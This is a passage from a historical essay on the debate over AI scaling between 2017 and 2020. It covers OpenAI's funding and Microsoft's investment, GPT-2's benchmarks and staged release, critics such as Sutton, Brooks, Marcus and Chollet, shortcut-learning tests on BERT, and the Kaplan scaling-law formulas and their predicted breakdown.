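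Carey was not arguing that scale was useless. On a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, 3.5 more years of the trend would reach the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, summarised a gloomier conclusion drawn by his colleague Ben Garfinkel. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken 300,000 times the compute, each further multiplication of compute would probably improve AI less than they had assumed, and such increases would soon be unaffordable. *On AI and Compute* conceded much of this, but replied that observers might be underrating what current systems could do. The same chart could therefore make a reader more or less optimistic, depending on how impressive they found systems such as AlphaGo Zero.

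The critics were right that the trend would not last, and it ended sooner than Carey's ceilings required. GPT-3 arrived 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used about twice as much compute, while the trend implied a roughly 550-fold increase. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, estimated that an experiment large enough to match the trend would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That was well under $20 billion, so laboratories had fallen behind the trend long before cost would have forced them to. But the slowdown applied to the largest experiments of any kind. Language models had started with so much less compute that OpenAI could increase it more than 3,000-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-3 and only slightly exceed AlphaGo Zero's.

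### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's donors could pay for the GPUs Sutskever wanted in 2017, but not for the spending he expected later. Fortune (2024) reported, using the company's figures, that Musk gave less than $45 million in total and other donors more than $90 million. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that the next three years called for custom AI hardware, a "massive AI data center" and the best software team. He had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. In the same email, he proposed that OpenAI try its best to remain a non-profit.

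In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company controlled by the non-profit, with a cap on investors' returns of 100 times their money for the first round. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, talented staff and AI supercomputers. Altman later testified at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

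Critics at the time found the cap hard to take seriously. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that Google's early investors had made only about 20 times their money, and asked how a company planning to exceed that could also promise not to concentrate power. Brockman answered that AGI would be worth far more than any existing company. To anyone who doubted that OpenAI would build AGI, the cap therefore seemed too high to limit returns.

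When Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard of OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered whether the big donors knew. He wrote in an email, which GeekWire later published, that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawsuit made much the same complaint. The jury found in 2026 that he had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits.

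### Microsoft's billion

Microsoft was already renting compute to OpenAI at a steep discount. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the 2016 proposal, which offered $60 million worth for $10 million. After the 2017 Dota win, Altman asked for far more, with discounts that Sherwood News put at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to PC Gamer, the Xbox division liked the idea of using the research in games, but not enough to pay for it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained in January 2018 that Microsoft was just discounting hardware and learning nothing useful in return. Scott wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI".

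By June 2019 Scott had changed his advice. In an email to Nadella with the subject *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he said that the interesting thing about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain was "the scale of their ambition", which was shaping everything from data centres to chips and networks. He was also "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind (quoted in Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July and became its exclusive cloud provider.

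Microsoft could make this investment without believing the scaling hypothesis. Nadella had objected in 2018 that OpenAI's work taught Microsoft nothing, but in 2019 Scott argued that Google had learned to build better infrastructure by serving customers as demanding as OpenAI. Scott told the court in 2026 that most people at Microsoft had been very skeptical of OpenAI's claims. The public announcement drew a more practical criticism, that the companies had not disclosed that part of the $1 billion was credit for Microsoft's own cloud, as Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020.

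### Conviction or lack of alternatives

A less flattering explanation of OpenAI's strategy is that it could not match Google in researchers, papers or parallel projects, so it put what it had into a few very large experiments and described this as a belief about AI. The emails partly support this. Musk told the staff on launch day that rivals had them "outmanned and outgunned". Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, against OpenAI's 600, but that DeepMind allowed only 50 per researcher. A small laboratory could hope to beat a large one on a single experiment if the large one divided its machines among hundreds of people. Sutskever also had a competitive reason for buying hardware, since he wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

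Sutskever ranked clusters below ideas in February 2016 but put them first in the summer of 2017. Between those dates, researchers had learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, and OpenAI had watched its Dota program improve as it added GPUs. Rivalry with Google does not explain the timing, because Google was just as far ahead at both dates. Hardware would also have been an unwise choice for a laboratory that only wanted to avoid Google's strengths, since Google had more than a hundred times as much of it as OpenAI.

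Musk agreed that AI needed enormous amounts of compute, and for that reason he thought OpenAI was finished. In December 2018 he gave it a 0% chance of staying relevant and wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He had wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla, so he wasn't neutral, but his advice was a sensible response to OpenAI's position. The others carried on. Nine days before Musk's message, Altman had told him that they had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". They restructured to pay for something much larger than the laboratory they already had.

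Personal financial gain also played some part. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions in the negotiations. This helps explain why they accepted a for-profit company so readily, but it explains less well why they wanted to spend so much of the proceeds on computers.

So OpenAI's leaders probably did believe in compute, and competition made acting on that belief urgent. But they were not yet focused on language models. The "credible path" Brockman described in January 2018 was self-play among competing programs, as in Dota and Go. Altman's update of December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, put language third, after Dota and a robot hand. He hoped that within a year OpenAI could "generate short stories and a good dialogue bot".

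## 2019: GPT-2 and the case for built-in structure

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the story-writing system that Altman had hoped for, in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and make rudimentary attempts at translating, summarising and answering questions, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word.

### What GPT-2 could do

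Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, guessed that a large enough model would learn to do tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing them helps to predict the text. The web has many unintended demonstrations of this kind, such as a journalist quoting a politician in French and then giving the English, or a forum user writing "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and summing up a long post. They needed varied text of decent quality, so they collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 "karma", a rough sign that someone had found the link worthwhile. The collection, WebText, held about 8 million documents (40 gigabytes). They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

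The team trained four transformers on WebText. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, and the largest, called GPT-2, was 13 times bigger. The team then tested the models on standard benchmarks without training them on the benchmarks' own data.

| Parameters | Guessing a passage's last word (LAMBADA), % right | Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), perplexity | Shuffled news sentences (One Billion Word), perplexity |
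|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0 | 37.5 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 55.5 | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 60.1 | 22.1 | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Best earlier system | 59.2 | 18.3 | 21.8 |

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. On the Wikipedia articles, each doubling in size lowered the loss by about 0.23 nats per word between the two smallest models, 0.16 between the middle two and 0.23 between the two largest, so there was no sign of a plateau. The results on the news sentences were less favourable to scaling, since the gain per doubling fell from about 0.19 nats to 0.06. Radford and colleagues attributed GPT-2's poor result on this test partly to the shuffling of the sentences, which destroys any context longer than a sentence, but that does not obviously explain why the gains shrank.

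GPT-2 did poorly on most practical tasks, and Radford and colleagues called its performance without task-specific training "far from use-able". Its summaries of news stories barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, the standard scale for translation, when translating from French, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It scored 5 when translating into French. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up. Radford tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right. GPT-2 did better at reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, although it often used tricks such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

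The scores rose with model size, which mattered more for the scaling hypothesis than how high they were. The smallest model answered no more than 1% of the factual questions correctly, and GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly. GPT-2 also still underfitted WebText, meaning that it had not yet learned all it could from the data. Its loss was about the same on training text as on unseen text, and was still falling with more training. A model that had merely memorised the web would have done much better on the training text. Radford and colleagues cited the Baidu curves and suggested that similar trends, though much noisier, held for individual tasks and continued past a billion parameters.

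### The quarrel over the release

OpenAI at first published only the smallest version of GPT-2, which was 8% of the full size, citing "concerns about malicious applications". In May it switched to what MIT Technology Review described as a staged release of steadily larger versions, and the next was about a quarter of the full size. In August it released a version half the full size, arguing that the problems of large models would grow and that laboratories needed practice in publishing them responsibly. It released the full model in November.

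Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called its conduct the opposite of open and accused it of hype and fear-mongering. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". OpenAI set up its capped-profit company less than a month after announcing GPT-2, which gave the charge some support, but timing is weak evidence of motive. Withholding the full-size model did not achieve much. In August two graduates of Brown University announced that they had trained their own copy of it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

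Both sides of this dispute, and the public, argued about how dangerous the samples were. A MetaFilter thread titled *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) soon turned to fake reviews, bigoted text and Russian trolls. The effect of size got much less attention, and the release policy made it hard to examine. Until May, outsiders could run only a model as small as GPT-1, so anyone who tried it and was unimpressed had seen only the low end of the trend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), who had used GPT-2 heavily, later described it as arguably a fundamental advance because it had shown the power of much bigger transformers "when people didn't know about that power". He thought the summarising and question-answering tests were goofy, and useful mainly for showing how much the model had learned without being trained for those tasks.

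### A dream or a slurry

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was one of the few early commentators to ask what GPT-2 must have learned to write as it did. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, Alexander (2019) discussed a story GPT-2 had generated from OpenAI's one-sentence prompt about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, and had the heroes win and give rousing speeches. The details were inconsistent, including whether there were one or two Rings. Alexander compared the story to a dream because, on one theory, the brain is also a prediction machine and runs without correction from the senses during sleep.

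He offered several explanations for the likeness, one of which bears directly on scale. Keeping track of characters and scenes may be the hardest part of predicting text, and so the first thing an underpowered predictor fails at. If so, a more powerful predictor should be able to do it.

A machine-learning researcher told Scott Alexander that GPT-2 was still a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended the internet into slurry. Alexander answered that people do the same. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a more careful one changes the words, and the most careful keeps only the idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. He thought GPT-2 and the human brain differed in how thoroughly they blended their sources.

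Alexander and his correspondent disagreed very little about the samples, and Alexander's readers could not settle the matter from them either. One complained that an essay on the American Civil War read as if OpenAI had trained the model on pupils padding out their homework. Another replied that this was impressive, because the prompt had asked for homework. Alexander's argument has a gap, because even if people and GPT-2 both learn by prediction, it doesn't follow that a model trained only to predict text will ever blend that text finely enough, which is what his correspondent doubted.

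### Sutton's lesson and two replies

A month after GPT-2, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known argument for relying on compute. Sutton (2019) claimed that over 70 years, researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. In his account, this helped at first, and they enjoyed it, but progress then levelled off. Eventually someone overtook them with a simple, general method and far more computation.

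Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess specialists had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when massive search beat the world champion in 1997. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants who used their knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that relied less on human knowledge and more on computation. Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as if their computers would never get faster. That is nearly true during a single project, when human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better, but computation becomes much cheaper over a slightly longer period. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods that keep improving with more computation, namely search and learning, and should leave out their ideas about space, objects or other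 minds.

Sutton gave no timeline, so a researcher with a three-year grant could accept his argument and still build in some grammar. He also didn't mention GPT-2, which fits his lesson imperfectly. OpenAI built almost no linguistics into the model, but every sentence in its training data, WebText, came from a person. *The Bitter Lesson* is about what researchers put into a system's design, and *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that this omits the training data. Sutton came to share this doubt, and in a 2025 interview quoted in Rogers (2026), he described language models as a use of massive computation but also as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

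Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, replied within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that the successes had needed as much human ingenuity as ever, only in different places. Image classifiers work because people designed convolution, a layout that lets a network recognise an object anywhere in the frame. People also choose the architecture, run the training and label the data. Networks performed worse where designers had left something out. One classified a stop sign with tape on it as a speed-limit sign. No driver would make that mistake, because stop signs are red, but the network could not reliably identify an object's true colour. Brooks added that children learn from a handful of examples, that Moore's law was slowing, and that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with the brain's 20. He wanted people to count all the resources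 a solution requires, including human work.

Sutton had already allowed for convolution, so that example weakens his argument less than Brooks supposed. The point about labels was stronger in 2019, but it applied much better to image classifiers than to GPT-2, which was trained without labelled data. Brooks also reported that at a National Academy of Sciences workshop on deep learning the week before, he had found more support for designing specialised structure than for massive computation, in "something of a backlash" against Sutton's view.

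Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought both positions needed to specify how much data was available. According to Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, Welling based his reply on the trade-off between bias and variance. A model with few built-in assumptions can fit almost anything, so with little data it fits chance patterns in its sample. Assumptions prevent this but cause errors where they are wrong. A designer can therefore leave them out when data is plentiful, but has to build in human knowledge when it is scarce. Welling's example was the self-driving car, which will never have enough recordings of rare situations and so needs some built-in physics.

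Google researchers soon obtained a result that fits Welling's account closely. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues trained transformers with very little of the image-specific structure that Brooks had praised. The transformers did a few points worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. For language, the practical question was therefore whether the web held enough text for models to do without built-in grammar, and in 2019 nobody had yet run out of text.

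### Marcus's case for innate structure

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, had been making the opposite case since the 1990s. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) listed ten limits of the method. Deep learning needed enormous amounts of data, whereas a person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say who has one. Its learning was shallow, so a network that played the video game Breakout superbly could fail when someone moved the paddle. It had no natural way to represent how phrases nest within a sentence, it could not tell causes from correlations, and nobody could fully trust its answers. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with systems that manipulate symbols according to rules, and with some of the innate knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants.

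He conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything else, but he objected that the world keeps producing situations unlike those in any training set.

Gary Marcus saw GPT-2 as a nearly ideal test of an old philosophical dispute, as he explained in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). Kant thought the mind starts with built-in frameworks, while Locke thought it gets nearly everything from experience. GPT-2 had no built-in nouns, verbs or sentence trees, and no built-in notion of objects, space or time, so if it understood language, Locke was more or less right.

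Marcus credited GPT-2 with almost always writing grammatical sentences, keeping to a topic and coping with typing errors. When a prompt described someone who grew up in Athens, it added that the person spoke fluent Greek, although nobody had given it a table of cities and languages. He then tested whether it could keep track of a situation. When he described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. When told that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it merely repeated that A is bigger than B. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had dismissed the counting errors as a quirk of numbers, so Marcus also tested it on questions about people, animals and places, with similar results. GPT-2 got 20.6% right on a pilot benchmark of such questions.

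Marcus's most revealing questions were about geography. GPT-2 was right about big cities, but it had people from Mykonos speaking Creole and people from Hamburg speaking English. It was inconsistent even when Marcus supplied the relevant fact. He wrote that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi was in Greece, and on successive attempts GPT-2 had the man speaking Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". A believer in scale could attribute the Mykonos error to a lack of text about Mykonos in WebText, but more text about Delphi should not have been necessary when the prompt already said where it was.

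Sutskever had told The New Yorker (2019) that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only part of comprehension. His example was Shakespeare's comparison with a summer's day, which the audience understood without having predicted it. He thought GPT-2's admirers had fallen for the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with insight when it was only matching keywords.

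Anyone could reproduce the failures in a browser. Marcus concluded that empiricism had received "every advantage in the world" and had so far not worked, and that it was time to invest in different approaches. But Radford and colleagues had reported that GPT-2 was still underfitting and still improving with size, so the approach had not had every advantage. Marcus also tested only one size of model, so his results could not show whether the errors were becoming rarer as models grew. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis put similar questions to GPT-3 in 2020.

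### Tests built to catch a shortcut

Marcus's examples were anecdotes. In 2019, two groups of language researchers ran controlled tests on BERT to find out whether high benchmark scores meant what they seemed to. By then models were beating standard tests so quickly that a team led from New York University had replaced its GLUE benchmark with a harder one, SuperGLUE, after a year. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, later told Quanta Magazine that benchmarks had become "a scaling game", which he didn't find interesting in itself.

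In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. They suspected that models had learned to say yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut usually works, but it fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The team used templates for this shortcut and two related ones to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, a test they called HANS. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs.

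BERT scored 84% on the ordinary inference test. On HANS, it was almost always right where the shortcut worked. Where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, BERT was right at most about a fifth of the time on each of the three types, while random guessing would have scored half.

Another model tested, SPINN, received each sentence with its grammatical tree, the kind of structure that linguists wanted to build in, but it also failed most of the misleading pairs. When the team added pairs like those in HANS to BERT's training set, most of BERT's errors disappeared. The network could represent the distinction, but its original training data contained only a few hundred examples in which the word-matching rule failed. Later, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times from different random starting points and found that scores on the ordinary test gave almost no indication of which rule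 a copy had learned. All 100 copies scored about 84% on that test, but their accuracy on misleading pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66%.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted BERT's high score on a test of argument comprehension. The test supplies a claim, a reason for it and two possible unstated assumptions, and the model must pick the assumption that makes the argument work. BERT reached 77%, just 3 points below untrained people. Niven and Kao then hid the claim and the reason. Neither assumption is correct without an argument, so BERT should have done no better than guessing, but it still reached 71%. It was exploiting differences in wording, such as the word "not" appearing more often in the right answer than in the wrong one.

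To remove such clues, they added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the two answers swapped, so every word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This was the best experimental evidence the doubters had. It called into question the link between lower loss and useful ability, because a bigger model might score higher on benchmarks simply by finding more clues of this kind. However, neither group measured how the errors changed with scale, and both tested fine-tuned models, which can learn shortcuts from a flawed training set whatever their size. Niven and Kao's training set had little more than 1,200 examples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that larger models with more pretraining did better on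 tests like HANS because they learned more from the few counterexamples in their training data. Pretraining hardly helped when counterexamples were even scarcer.

### Chollet on skill and intelligence

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created the popular deep-learning library Keras, raised a doubt that no benchmark score could answer. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a developer can buy skill at any given task, either by programming the solution in or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill bought in this way tells us about the developer's effort. He proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, his formula is roughly

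$$\text{intelligence} \sim \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The numerator is large when a task is very different from anything the system has encountered. The denominator grows with everything the system was given in its design or training. One of his examples was OpenAI's Dota system, which had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games using 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the system opening to the public, some ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

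The formula penalises hand-built knowledge as much as data, so Chollet was only partly an ally of Marcus. A chess program full of grandmasters' rules scores badly on it, and so does GPT-2. The formula also makes comparisons with people difficult, since evolution gave them prior knowledge that nobody has measured. Chollet therefore proposed comparing only systems that start from similar knowledge, and he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a test on that basis. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what psychologists think small children know, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret so that nobody could train on them. As far as he knew, no existing machine-learning method, including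 deep learning, could make progress on ARC.

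## 2020: the scaling-law papers and the limits they predicted

The critics of 2019 had mostly tested one size of model. Other researchers were training many small networks to find out what a larger one would do. Baidu's team had measured how error falls as data grows, but they had to search for the best network at every dataset size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, looked for a formula that would predict the error of a large network without any such search. Its core is

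$$\text{error} \approx \frac{a}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{m^{\beta}} + c$$

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of parameters and c is the floor. The middle term accounts for the limit that Baidu's team had met with networks of fixed size, and the first term sets a matching limit for a network that grows while its dataset does not.

The team fitted the formula to six image datasets and three text datasets. In one ImageNet test, they used only networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, to predict the error of every larger combination. The predictions were off by 4.5% on average, and by 0.5% in a similar test on Wikipedia articles. This was good evidence that small experiments can predict larger ones, but only over a modest range, since the largest language model had 41 million parameters, a small fraction of GPT-2's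 size. The team did not claim to have found the true law.

### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published measurements over a far wider range. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2. Their parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. They made this choice, which later turned out to matter, because the trend was much cleaner without the embeddings.

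They fitted three formulas for the loss L, in nats per token:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the compute in petaflop/s-days. Each formula holds only if the other resources are plentiful, and the compute formula also assumes the developer has chosen the best model size. The large constants depend on how the text is cut into tokens, so their values are not fundamental.

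The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, which lowers it to 2.19, and another doubling lowers it to 2.07. The table gives the equivalent figures for all three resources.

| Resource | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
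| Parameters | 95% | 84% | 9,100 times |
| Data | 94% | 80% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 97% | 89% | 1 million times |

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that a power law means diminishing returns. They also saw no sign of the trends departing from a power law over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. The formula for data had less evidence behind it, since it covered only two to three orders of magnitude.

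"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported that a transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. This was discouraging for researchers who designed such details, although a 3% reduction in loss was still worth about one and a half times as many parameters, because loss fell with parameter count as a power law with an exponent of only 0.076. The type of network still mattered. LSTMs, an older kind of language network, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later tokens, which had more context.

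### Large models and little text

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model must train it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each token, so it was best to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was about 10% above the level where it would eventually settle. Researchers usually trained a model until its loss was close to that level. Compared with that practice, stopping early took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

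"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. The paper stated, "Big models may be more important than big data." Baidu's team had found the opposite, that data should grow faster than the model.

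### Where the formulas contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this slow growth in data would eventually make their own formulas inconsistent. The argument goes as follows:

1. A larger model needs more text, or it will overfit, meaning that it learns chance details of its training text. Their measurements implied that the text should grow as N^0.74. Since N grows as C^0.73, the text should grow as about C^0.54.
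2. Under their advice, the text grows only as about C^0.27, even if the model never sees a token twice.
3. At some point, then, the amount of text will limit the loss. Combining the growth in step 2 with the data formula gives a loss that falls as about C^−0.03.
4. The compute formula has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.05. On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross.

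The table uses the constants they published.

| Compute, petaflop/s-days | Text used, billions of tokens | Loss from the compute formula | Lowest loss the data formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than any model could reach with that much text, so at least one formula must have failed by then. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the predictions cross at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Their paper rounds the growth in data in two slightly different ways, and using the other rounding moves the crossing to about 10^5 petaflop/s-days.

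Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that a model at the point where their scaling laws cross might have extracted all the reliable information in text. Its loss of 1.7 nats per token would then be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language is, and performance would level off there or earlier. Skeptics could therefore have quoted a numerical estimate of where scaling might end from the paper that did most to justify it. But Kaplan and colleagues added that progress near a floor should be judged by the remaining distance to it, so even a small fall in loss could represent a large gain in quality.

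"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the point where its predicted trends would cross as "still many orders of magnitude away". Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was within a factor of three of that point in compute and a factor of six in parameters.

### GPT-3 as a test of the formulas

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For that amount of compute, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives

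$$L = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{3{,}640}\right)^{0.050} \approx 1.76$$

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, fitted the relationship between validation loss and training compute as 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. This formula gives a loss of 1.73 at GPT-3's training compute. The paper reported that the power-law trend had continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure".

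The match to within 2% is less exact than it looks, because both numbers come from fitted lines rather than from GPT-3's measured loss. OpenAI had also changed the mixture of text and doubled the length of the passages. Still, the prediction could easily have failed. If the loss had stopped falling at around GPT-2's level, it would have been about 2.3, a difference too large for any change in the text mixture to hide.

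Branwen had read the scaling papers, but he admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the models other companies had built since GPT-2 made him think the curves were starting to bend. He thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. Since even a sympathetic reader discounted the papers' formulas, it is not surprising that others did too.

GPT-3 did not test the predicted breakdown. For 300 billion tokens, the data formula gives a minimum loss of 1.64, slightly below the loss the compute formula predicted for GPT-3, so both formulas could still be right. In the summer of 2020, someone could have accepted all these measurements and still expected GPT-3 to be among the last models to benefit from scaling.

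### The claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss

In his essay, Branwen also makes the widely read claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The comparison appears to mix bits and nats. He took the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 on held-out WebText, which gives 3.32 bits. The 1.73 comes from the GPT-3 team's formula and is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, which Kaplan and colleagues' formula also gives for a model of that size.

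| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, nats per token | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Loss, bits per token | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |
| Perplexity | 10 | 5.7 | 43% |

The loss therefore fell by about a quarter from GPT-2 to GPT-3, while the perplexity nearly halved. These figures are approximate because OpenAI measured the two models on different test sets. Halving the loss would also have contradicted Branwen's main point, that GPT-3 had landed on the predicted line. On that line, halving the loss takes nearly 2 million times the compute, and GPT-3 used only about 3,600 times as much as GPT-1 and a smaller multiple of what GPT-2 used.

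The correction strengthens his wider argument. Branwen asked what another fall of about 30% in the loss might bring if a 50% fall had produced GPT-3's new abilities, but those abilities had come with a 25% fall. By his extrapolation, a thousand times more compute would lower the loss to about 1.24, a slightly larger relative fall than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He recognised that the trend might give way to more sharply diminishing returns before then.

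### Whether a lower loss brings new abilities

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring useful abilities. They compared the loss to economic growth, which is smooth in total but doesn't reveal which technologies produce it. The GPT-3 team raised a more specific version of this worry, that a larger model might lower its loss only by learning "spurious details" of its training text.

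Some language researchers thought scaling had already begun to fail on useful tasks. They cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which OpenAI had used on GPT-2. Doubling the size of the record-holding model had improved the score by only 1.5%, and they concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". The GPT-3 team quoted this and replied that GPT-3 had beaten the record by 8 points without seeing any examples of the task. The critics had inferred a trend from two models built by different companies, which was much weaker evidence than a series of models trained in the same way.

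In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. In all four domains, the loss followed a power law with a floor. The best model size for a given amount of compute also grew at nearly the same rate in each domain, as compute raised to a power of about 0.7. These results made it less likely that the scaling trend was peculiar to English text.

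"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" also describes an experiment in which models trained to predict the pixels of small images were fine-tuned to name the object shown. Beyond about 10 million parameters, the pixel loss was close to its floor and had nearly stopped improving, but the classification error kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic axes. The experiment shows that a flattening loss is poor evidence that a model has nothing more to learn, though it doesn't prove that language works the same way.

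Mathematics results from Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI gave some support to skeptics such as Marcus and Chollet, who had argued that the real test of a system is how it handles situations unlike its training. The team trained models on problems up to a certain difficulty and tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they also did better on the ordinary ones. A large and a small model with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems. The team concluded that size brought no benefit to "strong generalization" beyond the improvement on ordinary problems.

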